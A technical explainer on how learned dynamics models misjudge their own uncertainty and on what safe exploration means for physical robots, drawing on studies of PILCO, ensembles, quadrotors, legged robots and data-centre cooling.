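The constant $B$ limits how much the true dynamics may differ from the prior guess, on a scale that weights rapid variation heavily. $\gamma_{nT}$ is the most information that $nT$ records could provide, and $d_x$ is the number of state variables. For $B=2$, $\gamma_{nT}=10$, $d_x=5$ and $\delta=0.01$, $\beta$ is about 7.9, so the bound extends almost eight standard deviations on each side. The bound holds for all inputs and episodes simultaneously.

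The result assumes independent Gaussian noise, a suitable similarity function and a known $B$. Data from slow laps cannot confirm the similarity function or $B$ for a speed of 3 m/s, so the guarantee at that speed depends on the engineer's assumptions.

Many experiments measure a weaker property called *coverage*, the share of test errors that fall within one or two standard deviations. For a normal distribution, these shares should be 68% and 95%. Coverage is an average over the test inputs, so a model can score perfectly and still be badly wrong at every input near the block.

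### How PILCO deals with model bias

Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced PILCO in 2011 as an answer to model bias. It averages over all the functions that are plausible under a Gaussian process instead of choosing one. Its rollout is a sequence of normal distributions, each with a mean $\mu_t$ and a covariance $\Sigma_t$, which can be pictured as a cloud of possible states. Each step updates the cloud:

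$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+\mu_\Delta,\qquad \Sigma_{t+1}=\Sigma_t+\Sigma_\Delta+C+C^{\top}.$$

The predicted change in state has mean $\mu_\Delta$ and covariance $\Sigma_\Delta$, and $C$ is the covariance between the state and its change. Since $\Sigma_\Delta$ includes the model's uncertainty, the distribution of predicted states tends to widen when it enters a region without data.

The true distribution after a step is not normal and has no simple formula. PILCO calculates its exact mean and covariance and ignores the rest of its shape, a technique called moment matching. Deisenroth and colleagues compared this with linearisation, which needs less computation because it replaces the Gaussian process's average prediction with a straight line around the mean of the input distribution. On the simulated cart and pole, moment matching succeeded in about 95% of tests and linearisation in about 83%. They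 attribute the difference largely to linearisation underestimating the variance, an error that often grows over a long horizon.

A single cloud of predicted states describes the future poorly when the possible trajectories split. If the car may pass the block on either side, the mean of the cloud can lie inside the block. Deisenroth and colleagues saw such splits early in learning on a simulated double pendulum. The trained policy later kept the trajectories together, so the approximation became good.

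PILCO also treats its model uncertainty as independent noise at every step, the mistake that gave 4.5 cm instead of 20 cm in the ice example. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that this can understate the uncertainty, but note that moment matching usually errs on the cautious side. The two errors are not guaranteed to cancel. In practice, PILCO worked even on an imprecise robot arm costing about $370, which learned to stack foam blocks from about 50 seconds of operation per block.

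### Running only the policies that look safe

PILCO can penalise predicted collisions, but it carries out whatever policy the search produces. Polymenakos and colleagues added a check before each trial. From the predicted cloud at step $t$ they calculate the probability $q_t$ that the state is safe, and multiply these over the episode:

$$Q=\prod_{t=1}^{T}q_t .$$

The machine runs the policy only if $Q$ exceeds a threshold, which is 0.9 in the experiments. The search maximises $R+\xi Q$, where $R$ is the expected total reward and $\xi$ is a weight. If a policy fails the check, the algorithm raises $\xi$ and searches again. It lowers $\xi$ when a policy passes easily, so that the next search can aim for more reward.

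The product $Q$ of the per-step safety probabilities $q_t$ shrinks over long episodes. Fifty steps with $q_t=0.998$ give $Q=0.905$. This is too cautious if one unknown, such as the grip on the ice, is behind every possible violation, because the chance of staying safe throughout could then be as high as 0.998.

In the main experiment, two simulated cars approached a junction, and the learner controlled one by accelerating and braking. It counted as a collision if both cars were within a set distance of the junction at the same time. Each method had 48 training runs of up to 15 trials.

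| Method | Trials | Collisions | Collisions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check, adjustable weight | 526 | 30 | 5.7% |
| No check, fixed weight 1 | 720 | 614 | 85% |
| No check, fixed weight 10 | 720 | 32 | 4.4% |
| No check, fixed weight 20 | 720 | 81 | 11% |

The check kept collisions below the permitted 10%. A fixed weight of 10 led to slightly fewer collisions per trial but somewhat worse driving performance. An engineer could not have known in advance that 10 was a good choice, and even doubling it gave worse results. In one of the 48 runs, the algorithm never found a policy that passed the check, so the car made no trials and learned nothing.

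The second simulation modelled two rooms with a shared air supply. The learner had to warm one room from 15 °C to 20 °C without letting the other exceed 20.5 °C. Ordinary PILCO broke the limit in 4.5 of 5 episodes on average. The check prevented all violations and hardly changed the typical temperature error (0.95 °C against 0.94 °C). A fixed penalty also prevented violations, but its error was 1.24 °C.

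On a simulated swimming robot with limits on its joint angles, the checked method broke the limits in an average of 1.0 of 10 episodes, exactly the permitted rate. A light fixed penalty gave 7.4 such episodes and a heavy one 0.3. The best return was 10.6 with the light penalty, 4.8 with the heavy penalty and 7.6 with the checked method. These counts of episodes exclude ten initial episodes of random actions, which supplied the model's first data and could not be checked. Polymenakos and colleagues did not test the method on hardware. $Q$ is also a probability under the model, so if the length-scale is too long, a policy that drives the impossible swerve could pass the check.

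### Ensembles that agree on a wrong answer

In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed using ensembles to measure a neural network's uncertainty, and a year later Chua and colleagues used them for learned dynamics. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) describe these *probabilistic ensembles* as the typical choice in successful recent methods that work from measured positions and speeds instead of images.

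Each member $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. Eisele and colleagues train such members by making the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. For a single number $y$, this means minimising

$$\tfrac12\ln\sigma_m^2+\frac{(y-\mu_m)^2}{2\sigma_m^2}.$$

The first term penalises a large variance and the second penalises a variance too small for the errors that occur, so the best value is the average squared error. The average of the $\sigma_m^2$ then estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual measure of disagreement between $M$ members,

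$$u=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|\mu_m-\bar\mu\|^2,$$

with $\bar\mu$ as their common average. This is the epistemic term from the ice example, except that a handful of trained networks stands in for all plausible functions.

It is doubtful that the networks in an ensemble are a fair sample of the models that fit the data. Five networks of the same design, trained on the same slow laps, may all continue the straight line and predict turn rates of 5.9, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1 at 3 m/s. The standard deviation of these predictions is 0.06, but the true value under rule B is 3.3, so the error is about 42 times the standard deviation. Resampling the records for each network would not help, because every sample would still contain only slow laps.

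*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyzes a case where the size of an ensemble's disagreement has little to do with the data. The model is linear, with more weights than records, and each member starts from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$. Training adjusts only the combinations of weights that the records constrain. In all other directions the members keep their starting values, so their disagreement at a new input reproduces the initial randomness. If the correct prior standard deviation of the weights is $\tau$, the ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times what it should be. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\tau=1$, it is a hundred times too small. If the training objective forces all members to a single answer, the disagreement can vanish even though the records don't determine the answer. Practical networks fall somewhere between these cases.

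### A test on data from a walking robot

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published ensemble called RWM-U on 200 seconds of recordings from a four-legged ANYmal D robot. Disagreement among the ensemble's members ranked its errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps (two seconds), but the ensemble greatly underestimated the size of those errors. Only 4.6% of them fell within one predicted standard deviation at that point, compared with 68% for a calibrated model.

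The design is part of the cause. The five members share all but the last layers of their network, so their predictions can differ only in how those layers use the shared output. The released program also feeds the average of the five predictions back to every member after each step, which keeps their differences from growing. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. But errors were larger than the disagreement implied even after a single step, so feeding back the average cannot be the whole explanation.

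Singh also found that the members' own variances collapsed towards zero and traced this to the training objective. The program draws a random prediction $\mu+\sigma\xi$, with $\xi$ a standard normal number, and minimises its squared error. On average this equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu+\sigma\xi-y)^2\big]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is smallest at $\sigma=0$ however noisy the robot is. RWM-U does not use these variances to train its policy, so the collapse does no direct damage there, but a user who took them for aleatoric uncertainty would conclude that the robot moves almost without noise.

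An engineer can use a good ranking to choose between plans, but not to determine whether the chance of a fall is 1% or 30%, which a threshold like that of Polymenakos and colleagues requires. The RWM-U paper does not claim calibrated intervals. A user can compensate for a constant factor by weighting the disagreement more heavily, but here the factor changed with the number of steps. Singh's evidence comes from one robot with one gait, and he trained no policy, so how much harm the wrong scale would do is still unknown.

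### Why recalibration does not reach new regions

One way to correct a model's uncertainty estimates is to compare its predicted standard deviations with its errors on held-out records, then multiply every standard deviation by the factor that makes them match. Singh did this separately for each prediction length, using nine episodes to find the factors and the tenth to test them. This corrected coverage within one standard deviation but not within two, so large errors remained more frequent than predicted. Results were mixed for models tested on episodes they had not trained on. All ten episodes showed the same robot walking with the same gait.

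In a region the machine has never visited, there are no measured errors to compare with the ensemble's disagreement. Suppose the five-network ensemble's typical error on held-out slow laps is 0.06, equal to its disagreement. The correction factor from those laps is then 1, but the factor needed at 3 m/s is 42. More slow laps would not reveal this gap, because rules A and B give the same results on all of them. Applying a factor of 42 everywhere would make the model useless at low speed, and only someone who already knew how the car behaves at 3 m/s could have chosen that number.

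*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) shows that disagreement can fail even to rank predictions by error outside the training data. It tested five versions of a model that predicts features of future images. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from the kind of policy the model had trained on, but only 0.027 with random actions. In a follow-up, the ranking got worse as either the starting situation or the later actions became less familiar. Adding a score for how closely an input resembled the training data improved the ranking but did not produce a calibrated error bound.

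### Robots that predict images

Many robots observe their surroundings mainly through a camera, and researchers train *world models* to predict the camera's view after a given action. These predictions can be physically impossible. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin et al., 2025) shows a predicted video in which a robot arm picks up a carrot that appears from nowhere. In another, a green object appears in the gripper as the arm reaches for a pot, then changes shape and colour. A planner that searched such videos for a successful grasp might choose an action that grasps nothing.

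Ensembles of video models with billions of parameters usually require too much computation, so Mei and colleagues trained a small additional network to estimate the probability $q$ that the error in each tiny part of the predicted video is below a chosen limit. In one version, the penalty is $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the part is accurate and 0 if it is not. The average penalty is lowest when $q$ matches how often parts of a certain kind are accurate, so if 70% of them are, the best estimate is $q=0.7$. The resulting maps showed the carrot and the green object as uncertain.

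Mei and colleagues then recorded 50 trajectories on a real arm, ten each with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects and gripper appearance. In the examples they show, the maps again highlighted the parts of the video that were wrong. But the theoretical guarantee covers only situations like those in the training data. The 70% is a frequency in that data and may differ in a new kitchen. On the ordinary test data, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.373 in one version of the method and −0.172 in another. Confidence tended to be lower where error was higher, but the relationship is too weak to rely on for any single prediction.

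Berger and colleagues studied a failure that is harder to spot than an invented object in a predicted video. It occurs in Dreamer, a widely used world model that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how that list changes. On four simulated tasks, they started rollouts from unfamiliar states and measured uncertainty with an ensemble of five predictors. The rollouts tended to drift back towards situations common in the training data. As they did, the ensemble's disagreement fell, even though the predicted robot moved further from what the real simulation did. In a comparable test, a probabilistic ensemble working from positions and speeds became unstable instead, and its high uncertainty gave a warning. The evidence for the drift is partly visual, and Berger and colleagues call those observations qualitative. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World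 Models* reports a similar movement towards the training data in its own models, but did not confirm the full pattern it had specified in advance.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) found that the latent model's own variance did not reflect the real randomness of the system, and so used a separately trained ensemble. For the workshop car with a camera, the drift would gradually turn a rollout onto the ice into a drive on dry floor, with falling uncertainty and a normal braking distance. Berger and colleagues also found that when the familiar situations had high reward, the model overestimated the reward the robot would receive.

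## What early errors cost on physical machines

After a crash in a simulator, the program resets the episode and tries again, but on hardware someone has to pick up the machine, check it and carry it back to the start. *World-Gymnast* (2026) lists operator time, wear and safety among the problems of learning on a real robot, and adds that robots handling objects fail often early in learning. A physical machine also keeps moving while the computer calculates, and it changes with use. Some failures, such as overheating a hall full of servers, are too dangerous to repeat just to learn how quickly they happen.

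### Learning to hover

In *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Drew and colleagues (2019) taught a 27-gram quadrotor, the Crazyflie, to hover. A built-in controller normally corrects its tilt 500 times a second. The researchers bypassed it and had a computer on the ground set each motor's power by radio, 25 or 50 times a second.

The first data came from random motor commands, with 124 records at the lower rate and 394 at the higher, or about five and eight seconds of flight. After training a neural network on these records, the computer repeatedly used it to simulate 5,000 random motor settings over 12 steps and chose the one that best kept the quadrotor level and steady. All the settings were close to the values at which a Crazyflie hovers, which made planning somewhat easier from the start. The quadrotor then flew in sets of ten flights,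 and each set added data for the model.

Motor delays made the prediction harder. A motor takes about 25 milliseconds to reach a new speed, but it receives a new command every 20 milliseconds. The next state therefore depends partly on earlier commands, so the researchers gave the network the last four states and actions instead of only the latest.

At 50 commands a second, the craft could barely stay level in its first set of controlled flights. By the third set, it was flying for more than two seconds, and with about three minutes of data in total, the best flights lasted up to six seconds. Lambert and colleagues, in their 2022 study of compounding errors, describe the recorded flights as mostly one to five seconds long. Most ended in loss of control because the craft tipped too far or drifted into a wall. An emergency stop cut the motors after a collision or when the tilt exceeded 40°.

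The drift came partly from the model and partly from the sensors, which measured tilt and acceleration but not position or speed. A steady tilt of 2° accelerates a quadrotor sideways at about 0.34 m/s², which, ignoring air resistance, moves it 4.3 m in five seconds. Without external position measurements, the Crazyflie's own controller also drifts into failure after about the same time.

Each crash also made the existing data less useful. After a collision, the motor settings needed to hover shifted by more than 10%, and replacing damaged parts changed the dynamics again. The gyroscope also became noisier with age. A series of flights at 75 commands a second began well, but after several collisions the craft no longer took off cleanly, so the researchers abandoned the data. More observations reduce epistemic uncertainty only if the machine's dynamics stay the same, and the calibrated bounds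 discussed earlier also assume one fixed function $f$.

The early crashes were somewhat useful because they provided data on steep tilts from which the craft later had to recover. Flight time was still rising with the amount of data when the experiment ended, but Lambert and his co-authors considered it unrealistic to collect much more without a safer way of learning.

### Machines that can stop

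The six-legged robot of Nagabandi and Kahn weighs about 30 g, hardly more than the Crazyflie quadrotor, and runs at up to 2.7 m/s. It moved at random for 17 minutes, while the quadrotor's random phase produced at most eight seconds of data. Stability matters more here than weight or speed, because the six-legged robot stays standing if its motors stop, while a quadrotor falls and hits the floor at 4.4 m/s from a height of one metre.

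Early errors do fairly little harm to a legged robot that cannot yet run. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged Unitree A1 with the Dreamer world model, without a simulator or demonstrations. The robot began on its back with its feet in the air, so when it later fell over, it had already practised getting up from that position. It rolled onto its feet within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. When the researchers then knocked it over repeatedly with a pole, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

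Even here, people protected the robot by fitting a printed shell, filtering out rapid commands that might have damaged the motors, and moving it whenever it reached the edge of the training area. A model-free learner given the same task learned only to roll over, and the researchers had to free its locked legs.

Wu and colleagues also trained two robot arms to move objects between bins, one in eight hours and the other in ten. They limited what a bad action could do. One arm, for example, could move up or down only while holding an object, and its gripper opened automatically above the correct bin. This arm made little progress in the first two hours because it rarely earned a reward. In one of the trajectories the model predicted for it, an orange ball turns green. The arm still learned to move about 2.5 objects a minute, so an impossible prediction need not ruin learning on a task where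 errors mostly waste time.

The surroundings can change too. The other arm had trained at night near large windows, and its performance collapsed at sunrise. It needed about five more hours of training to recover. Nagabandi and Kahn found that their small robot followed paths best on the surface where it had trained, and that a model trained on both carpet and styrofoam did worse than one trained for a single surface. On machines like these, early errors mainly waste time and cause wear, though Wu and colleagues warn that many hours of learning may make repairs necessary.

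### Colliding slowly first

A car can stop, but a fast collision may still damage it. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, let vehicles learn from collisions at low speed first. A set of neural networks took a camera image and a planned sequence of controls, and predicted the probability of a crash. If their raw outputs have average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the planner used

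$$\tilde P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+\lambda s)}},\qquad \text{expected collision cost}=c\,\tilde P\,v^2 .$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $c$ weights collisions, and $\lambda$ weights uncertainty. With $m=-3$ and no uncertainty, the estimated crash probability is 4.7%. With $s=2$ and $\lambda=1$, it rises to 27%, so the vehicle must drive about 2.4 times slower to keep the same expected cost.

In simulation, Kahn and his co-authors replaced the uncertainty estimate with a constant to check whether the estimate did more than slow the quadrotor down everywhere. Small constants did not improve safety, and a large one made the quadrotor safer but much worse at its task.

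A Parrot Bebop 2 quadrotor had to fly around one obstacle at a target speed of 1.6 m/s. A human pilot supplied its first data from four successful flights and two crashes. The pilot also took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm recorded each intervention as a collision. Across five complete runs per setting, accounting for uncertainty substantially reduced collisions, especially fast ones, but the quadrotor approached its target speed more slowly and was still below it at the end.

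A remote-controlled car received no demonstrations and was allowed to crash at full speed, while switches on its front recorded contact. Each run gave it about 15 minutes of driving. The car crashed 13% less often at speeds above 0.6 m/s when the planner included uncertainty. In the end, it completed almost 70% of drives without a collision, both with and without uncertainty in the planner.

The 13% difference is weak evidence because it rests on two runs per setting. If the ordinary version had 100 fast crashes, chance alone would produce a difference of 13 or more about one time in three. The car also estimated uncertainty with only five networks, compared with 50 in simulation, because it had to choose its actions in real time. A physical machine can therefore have a poorer uncertainty estimate than a simulated one using the same method.

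A robot can learn what an obstacle looks like from slow collisions, because a wall looks much the same at any speed, but slow collisions are less useful for learning how a vehicle moves. Kahn and colleagues assumed that the dynamics were already approximately known, so their method would not have revealed that the workshop car skids at 3 m/s.

### Exploring a server floor

A data centre is expensive to damage but reacts slowly, which gives a controller time to correct mistakes. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that learned to cool a large Google server floor. The floor had several dozen cooling units, each with a fan and a water valve. The controller had to keep air temperature and pressure near their targets at the lowest cost in power and water.

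The researchers used a linear model with steps of 30 seconds:

$$x_t=\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(A_kx_{t-k}+B_ku_{t-k}\big)+C\,d_{t-1}.$$

The list $x$ contains temperatures and pressures, $u$ the fan and valve settings, and $d$ outside influences such as server load. The matrices $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C$ are what the computer learns. Before learning, the model simply predicted that nothing would change. To collect data, the computer moved each setting at random between fixed limits:

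$$u_{t+1}=\max\big(u_{\min},\min(u_{\max},u_t+v_t)\big),$$

with $v_t$ drawn evenly between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Past operation supplied the limits $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$, and a small $\Delta$ spared the equipment from abrupt changes.

Lazic and colleagues tried three ways of collecting the training data and then ran each resulting controller for about a day.

| Training data | Average cost of control |
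|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110.2 |
| 3 hours of always acting on the current best model | 140.4 |
| 1 week of ordinary operation | 117.9 |

The costs are in arbitrary units and cover only times and places where temperature and pressure stayed near their targets. The week of ordinary operation contained 56 times as much data, but the old controllers had kept the floor so steady that the data showed little about how the fans and valves affected it. The controller that always acted on its current best model did worst, although its limits were also safe. Warmer incoming water may have contributed, but this controller also cost more than the others when Lazic and colleagues compared periods with similar water temperature and server load.

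The controller trained by exploration cut the floor's cooling costs by about 9% compared with the old controllers when it could control the air in the server aisles directly. It cost more than they did when the incoming water was cool and the load was also low. The researchers note that longer experiments would be needed to measure the saving precisely.

The safety of this exploration depended on separate limits for each fan and valve. During the random phase, each setting changes independently, so the fans are very unlikely to all reach their minimum at once. But a planner that minimises power use may lower many of them together, a combination for which the random phase provides little data. Replanning every 30 seconds reduces this danger because air temperature changes slowly. The paper describes the exploration as safe but does not report how often temperatures exceeded their limits. In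 the published NIPS reviews (2018), one reviewer asked whether the researchers had also monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration.

More recent reports of savings are hard to compare. *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* reports a 15–25% reduction in cooling energy, but gives a single range for both a simulation and a pilot installation. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), finds that researchers rarely connect a predictive model's accuracy with the energy it saves.

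### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent flight experiments tend to give the learner more to start with. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), the computer began with a simple physical model and learned only a correction to it. It also made the reference path more demanding as the quadrotor got better at following it. After two minutes of real flight, the quadrotor completed its course in 42% less time. The Crazyflie had needed a similar amount of data to hover for a few seconds, but the two results measure different things. The newer learner commanded thrust and rotation rates and left the individual motors to a lower-level controller, whereas the Crazyflie's had to learn to stay level.

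Learning a quadrotor's dynamics from scratch is still difficult. *Dreaming Falcon* (2025) reports a negative result for two world models, one with built-in physics. A recurrent neural network predicted its stored data accurately, but its predictions diverged on a 2.5-second sequence in which the craft went from hovering to forward flight. This is probably because the models learned the motion around particular operating conditions but not the transition between them.

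By contrast, Canales and colleagues' excavator learned from scratch. An excavator can do far more harm than a Crazyflie, but its hydraulic arm can hold its position when the valves close. An engineer can therefore stop a bad movement without the arm falling, though the stop may come too late for anyone already in its way.

Several groups working on robots that handle objects now treat failures as useful data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Happy Path* that successful demonstrations dominate robot training data, so world models have little experience of failed grasps. They generate failures in simulation, which avoids damaging real robots. *World Action Planner* (2026) fine-tunes a simulation-trained world model on ten failed attempts by a real robot. The model then produced realistic predictions of a successful placement, even for a can it had not seen during fine-tuning.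 The evidence is a set of example images, so it doesn't establish how often the predictions would be right.

*WorldSample*, which also starts from demonstrations, cut average training time on a real robot from 83 to 64 minutes. The failures and recoveries recorded during learning improved its world model. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* uses a world model more cautiously, to supply predictive features to a policy that learns to handle contact with a ball. The policy trains only on recorded interactions, so imagined trajectories can't introduce training errors, though it can still choose a bad action on the robot.

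### What a few trials can establish

To measure the danger of the early phase, researchers have to repeat the whole learning process from the beginning. Even a thousand later actions by the same robot are no substitute, because its model has already improved. The older trials include very few such repetitions.

| Machine | Complete learning runs | What the researchers report about failures |
|---|---|---|
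| Crazyflie | One learning curve at each of two control rates | Flight times, causes of failure and the share of flights lost to drift |
| Bebop 2 quadrotor | Five per setting | Crash speeds, with pilot interventions counted as collisions |
| Remote-controlled car | Two per setting | Crash speeds and the share of completed drives |
| A1 quadruped | One | Falls marked on a graph, with no total in the text |
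| Server floor | One exploration period described | No count of exceeded limits |

Suppose that a method completes $n$ independent learning runs without a serious accident. With 95% confidence, this rules out only accident probabilities above

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Five runs without an accident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an accident probability as high as 45% per run. Ruling out a probability above 1% takes 299 runs without an accident. Estimating the accident rate also requires observing accidents. When they are rare, the typical relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number observed. An error of 20% therefore takes about 25 accidents, which is acceptable with a toy car but not with an aircraft or a power station.

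Human supervision makes failure counts harder to interpret. When a pilot takes over before an expected crash, researchers can't tell whether the quadrotor would have avoided it or how hard it would have hit. The intervention protects the machine but also keeps the most serious outcomes out of the data. Researchers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to reset and machines that can survive the experiments. A success rate from such a trial applies to the robot, room and amount of supervision used.

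Fuller reporting would help even where more trials are impractical. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) lists all 90 of its real-robot trials and the cause of every failure, although its models were not learning on the robot. One model failed in 23 of 30 trials. In ten of these it ran out of turns, which only wasted time. In four it knocked the object over, and in two it stopped automatically in an unsafe pose. An overall success rate would not distinguish between these failures. The outcome also depended heavily on the task. The robot knocked over an air pump in all six trials that used it, whichever model was in control.

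## What safe while learning means, and what must be known beforehand

Methods for safe learning differ in which events they rule out, how often they allow other unsafe events, and what period these limits cover. Some guarantee that the car will never touch the block, while others allow an occasional crash as long as the average damage stays low.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) defines safe exploration as requiring every policy the machine runs while learning to be safe, not just the final one. A learner that crashes 500 times before it drives perfectly fails this requirement. The difference between requiring a safe final policy and requiring safety throughout learning is large in practice. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots on two tasks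 from Safety Gym, a standard benchmark, with a cost budget of 20 per episode. Two well-known algorithms for constrained problems repeatedly exceeded the budget, especially early in training, and still did so after their performance had settled.

### Four requirements

The strictest requirement is that the machine never enters an unsafe state. For the car, this means that $s_t\in S_{\text{ok}}$ at every step of every episode, where $S_{\text{ok}}$ is the set of states in which the car touches nothing. Yang and colleagues use this requirement and assume that the dynamics are deterministic. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, as with normally distributed noise, such a guarantee is usually impossible, because a rare gust can always push the car into the block.

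A weaker requirement allows an unsafe state with a small probability $\delta$:

$$\Pr(s_t\in S_{\text{ok}}\ \text{for all } t)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The period that "all $t$" covers matters. *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the limit over a finite number of steps, such as one episode. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves a bound that covers the whole of exploration. If each episode carries an independent 1% risk of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 300 episodes is 95%. To keep the total risk over those 300 episodes at 1%, each episode may carry a risk of only about 0.003%.

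*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* and Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, limit the expected cost instead:

$$J_c(\pi_n,f)\le d\quad\text{for every episode } n .$$

Here $J_c(\pi_n,f)$ is the expected total cost, under the true dynamics $f$, of the policy $\pi_n$ that the machine runs in episode $n$. Suppose a policy avoids all contact in 99 of 100 episodes, and in the remaining one scrapes along the block for 100 steps at a cost of 1 per step. Its expected cost is $0.01\times100=1$, so it meets a budget of 1. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the proofs rely on a calibrated model, so there is a small chance that even the expected cost exceeds the budget.

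Wachi and colleagues also consider a stricter budget, which the cost of every episode has to meet. The computer subtracts each cost from the remaining budget and allows only actions whose cost fits into what is left. With a budget of 1, the car could scrape the block for one step but not for a second. They give planetary exploration as an example of a task where a low average cost is not enough, because a single violation could end the mission.

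Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by whether the machine could still get home. Someone may recall it at a random time $T$. An exploring policy is acceptable if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr(\text{the machine reaches } s_0 \text{ from } s_T \text{ by following } \pi_r)\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where $s_0$ is the home state. The probability covers both the randomness of the system and the computer's uncertainty about the dynamics. An undamaged rover at the bottom of a crater violates this requirement if it cannot climb out, while a car that scrapes the block and drives home does not.

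| Requirement | Policy that scrapes for 100 steps in one episode of 100 |
|---|---|
| Safe final policy only | No limit while learning |
| No unsafe state ever | Violated |
| Unsafe state with probability at most $\delta$ per episode | Met if $\delta$ is 1% or more |
| Expected cost of at most 1 in every episode | Met |
| Return home with probability of at least 99% | Met, even if the scrape disables the car |

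### A car that has not crashed yet

A car is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall 8 m ahead, with no room to steer around it. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s each second, so it needs $v^2/2a=100/10=10$ m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from now on, it will hit the wall 1.1 seconds later at 4.5 m/s. A check of its current state for collisions would not detect the danger, because the car isn't touching anything yet.

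To guarantee that the car never enters an unsafe state, the computer therefore has to keep it out of irrecoverable states like this one. For the same reason, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires both a path out and a path back through safe states. Yang and colleagues restrict the machine to a *feasible zone*, a set of state-action pairs from which it can always continue without a violation.

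Now suppose the learned model estimates the braking at 7 m/s² and so predicts a stop in 7.1 m, with almost 90 cm to spare. According to this model, the car meets all four requirements, although it is already 2 m past the last point where it could have braked in time.

An estimate of 7 may also be the average of two equally plausible values, 5 on a wet road and 9 on a dry one. The real chance of stopping in time is then 50%, but planning with the average makes the stop look certain. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar counterexample to argue against judging safety by the average model. They also show that a rover can be unsafe even if a way home exists under each plausible model. If a valley has two exits and one is a trap, a way out exists whichever one it is, but a rover that doesn't know which exit to take is not safe there.

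They also object to defining safety by a set of permitted states, because risk depends on how often the machine visits them. If a machine has a 1% chance of sliding off an icy bridge each time it crosses, its chance of making a hundred crossings safely is about 37%. This objection does not apply to Yang and colleagues' zones, where every action is certain to be safe no matter how often the machine visits.

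Moldovan and Abbeel tested their requirement with a simulated rover, using height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could not leave a steep crater. They measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
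| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so a rover under even the strictest of these limits learned more than twice as much. A rover that applied the 98% limit to the average model did as badly as the unrestricted one. Planning took longer with the proper limit, 5.9 seconds per step compared with 1.6, and the method could not explore at all when the rover's return had to be certain. The results come from a single area, but they show that caution does not have to slow exploration where mistakes are permanent.

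### Why data alone cannot certify an action

The rover started with information about which slopes it could climb and lacked only an accurate map. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) points out that Moldovan and Abbeel's method needs such information, in the form of a known function that gives the machine's movements from the visible features of a place. Every safety guarantee needs some prior knowledge, for the following reason.

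1. When the computer chooses an action, it has only its records and the assumptions its engineers gave it.
2. If the machine has never taken that action in that state, at least two dynamics functions fit all the records and disagree about what the action will do.
3. Under one of these functions, the action is fatal.
4. Without assumptions, the computer has no grounds for rejecting that function.
5. At the start of learning, all this is true of every available action, including doing nothing.

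It follows that the computer cannot certify any action as safe.

Premise 2 is true because changing a function's output at an input with no records does not affect how well it fits the records. This is why two turning rules could fit the same slow laps. Premise 3 would be false for a machine too weak to damage anything, but relying on that weakness requires already knowing something about the dynamics. Premise 5 addresses the suggestion that the machine could stay where it is. Doing nothing is safe for a parked car because we know that parked cars stay put, but a hovering quadrotor that does nothing falls. Using probabilities does not remove the need for prior knowledge either, because someone has to decide beforehand how probable the fatal function is.

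*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) notes that in a linear system with one state variable and unknown parameters, no first action is safe for all values of those parameters. For example, suppose the system is $x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action, and the numbers $a$ and $b$ are unknown. If $x$ is now 1 and must stay between −2 and 2, then for any $u$, the values $b=1$ and $a=3-u$ would take $x$ to 3. Apart from terms that vanish over time, the paper's method needs just enough prior knowledge to identify some safe controller.

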